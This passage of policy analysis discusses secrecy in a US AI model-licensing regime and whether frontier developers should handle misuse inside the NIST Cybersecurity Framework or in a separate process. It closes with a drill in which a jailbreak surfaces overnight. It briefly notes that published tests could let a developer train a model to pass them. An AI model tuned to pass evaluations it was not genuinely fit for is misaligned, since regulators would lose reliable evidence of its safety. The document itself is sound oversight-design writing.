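Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Some secrecy about the tests is justified, since publishing them could help a developer train a model to pass them or show attackers what to look for. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify, because outsiders who cannot read the rules cannot check whether officials apply them equally to competing companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order, argues for relying on verifiable evidence over faith in institutions.

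### Extending the CSF or running a separate process

A developer that wants to deal with misuse could add outcomes to its CSF profile or run a separate process with its own staff and goals.

Extending the CSF has the advantage of familiarity. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, two of whose groups commented on NIST's draft, describes the CSF as widely accepted and adopted. Directors and auditors know how to read a profile, and a company that adds misuse to its profile will have to report on misuse whenever it reports on security. Misuse and security breaches also share evidence. A login from an unfamiliar country may only mean that a customer is traveling, and a request for an exploit may come from a professional tester. The two are much more suspicious when they come from the same account on the same night, but two teams that never talk could each dismiss what they saw.

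An extended profile would have conflicting goals. Staff would have to keep the service available but be ready to withdraw it, and keep conversations confidential but read some of them. A security department will probably settle such conflicts in favor of the goals it knows, particularly if few of its staff understand biology. NIST would also have to put advice for a handful of developers into a document meant for businesses such as restaurants and insurers.

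A separate process for misuse can start from the model's abilities and employ the right experts. Registered pathogen laboratories already keep a biosafety plan alongside their security plan, and NIST has a privacy framework alongside the CSF. The main danger is neglect, since even excellent reports from a small misuse team could be ignored if the team had no control over accounts or releases.

The separate process is the better design for a frontier developer, provided it shares customer records, logs and an emergency line with the security team. NIST AI 800-1 would be a reasonable starting point, with additions for accidents and for agents that act on their own. The developer's CSF profile then needs only a few extra outcomes, including one that specifies who can withdraw the model. A company that only builds an app on another developer's model can usually just extend its existing profile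 to cover stolen accounts, suspicious customers and reports to the developer.

A drill would test either design. Suppose a jailbreak appears online at three in the morning, and the only person on duty is an engineer who keeps the service running. The company should find out in advance whether that engineer can immediately turn off the model's ability to write exploits or has to wait for an executive.
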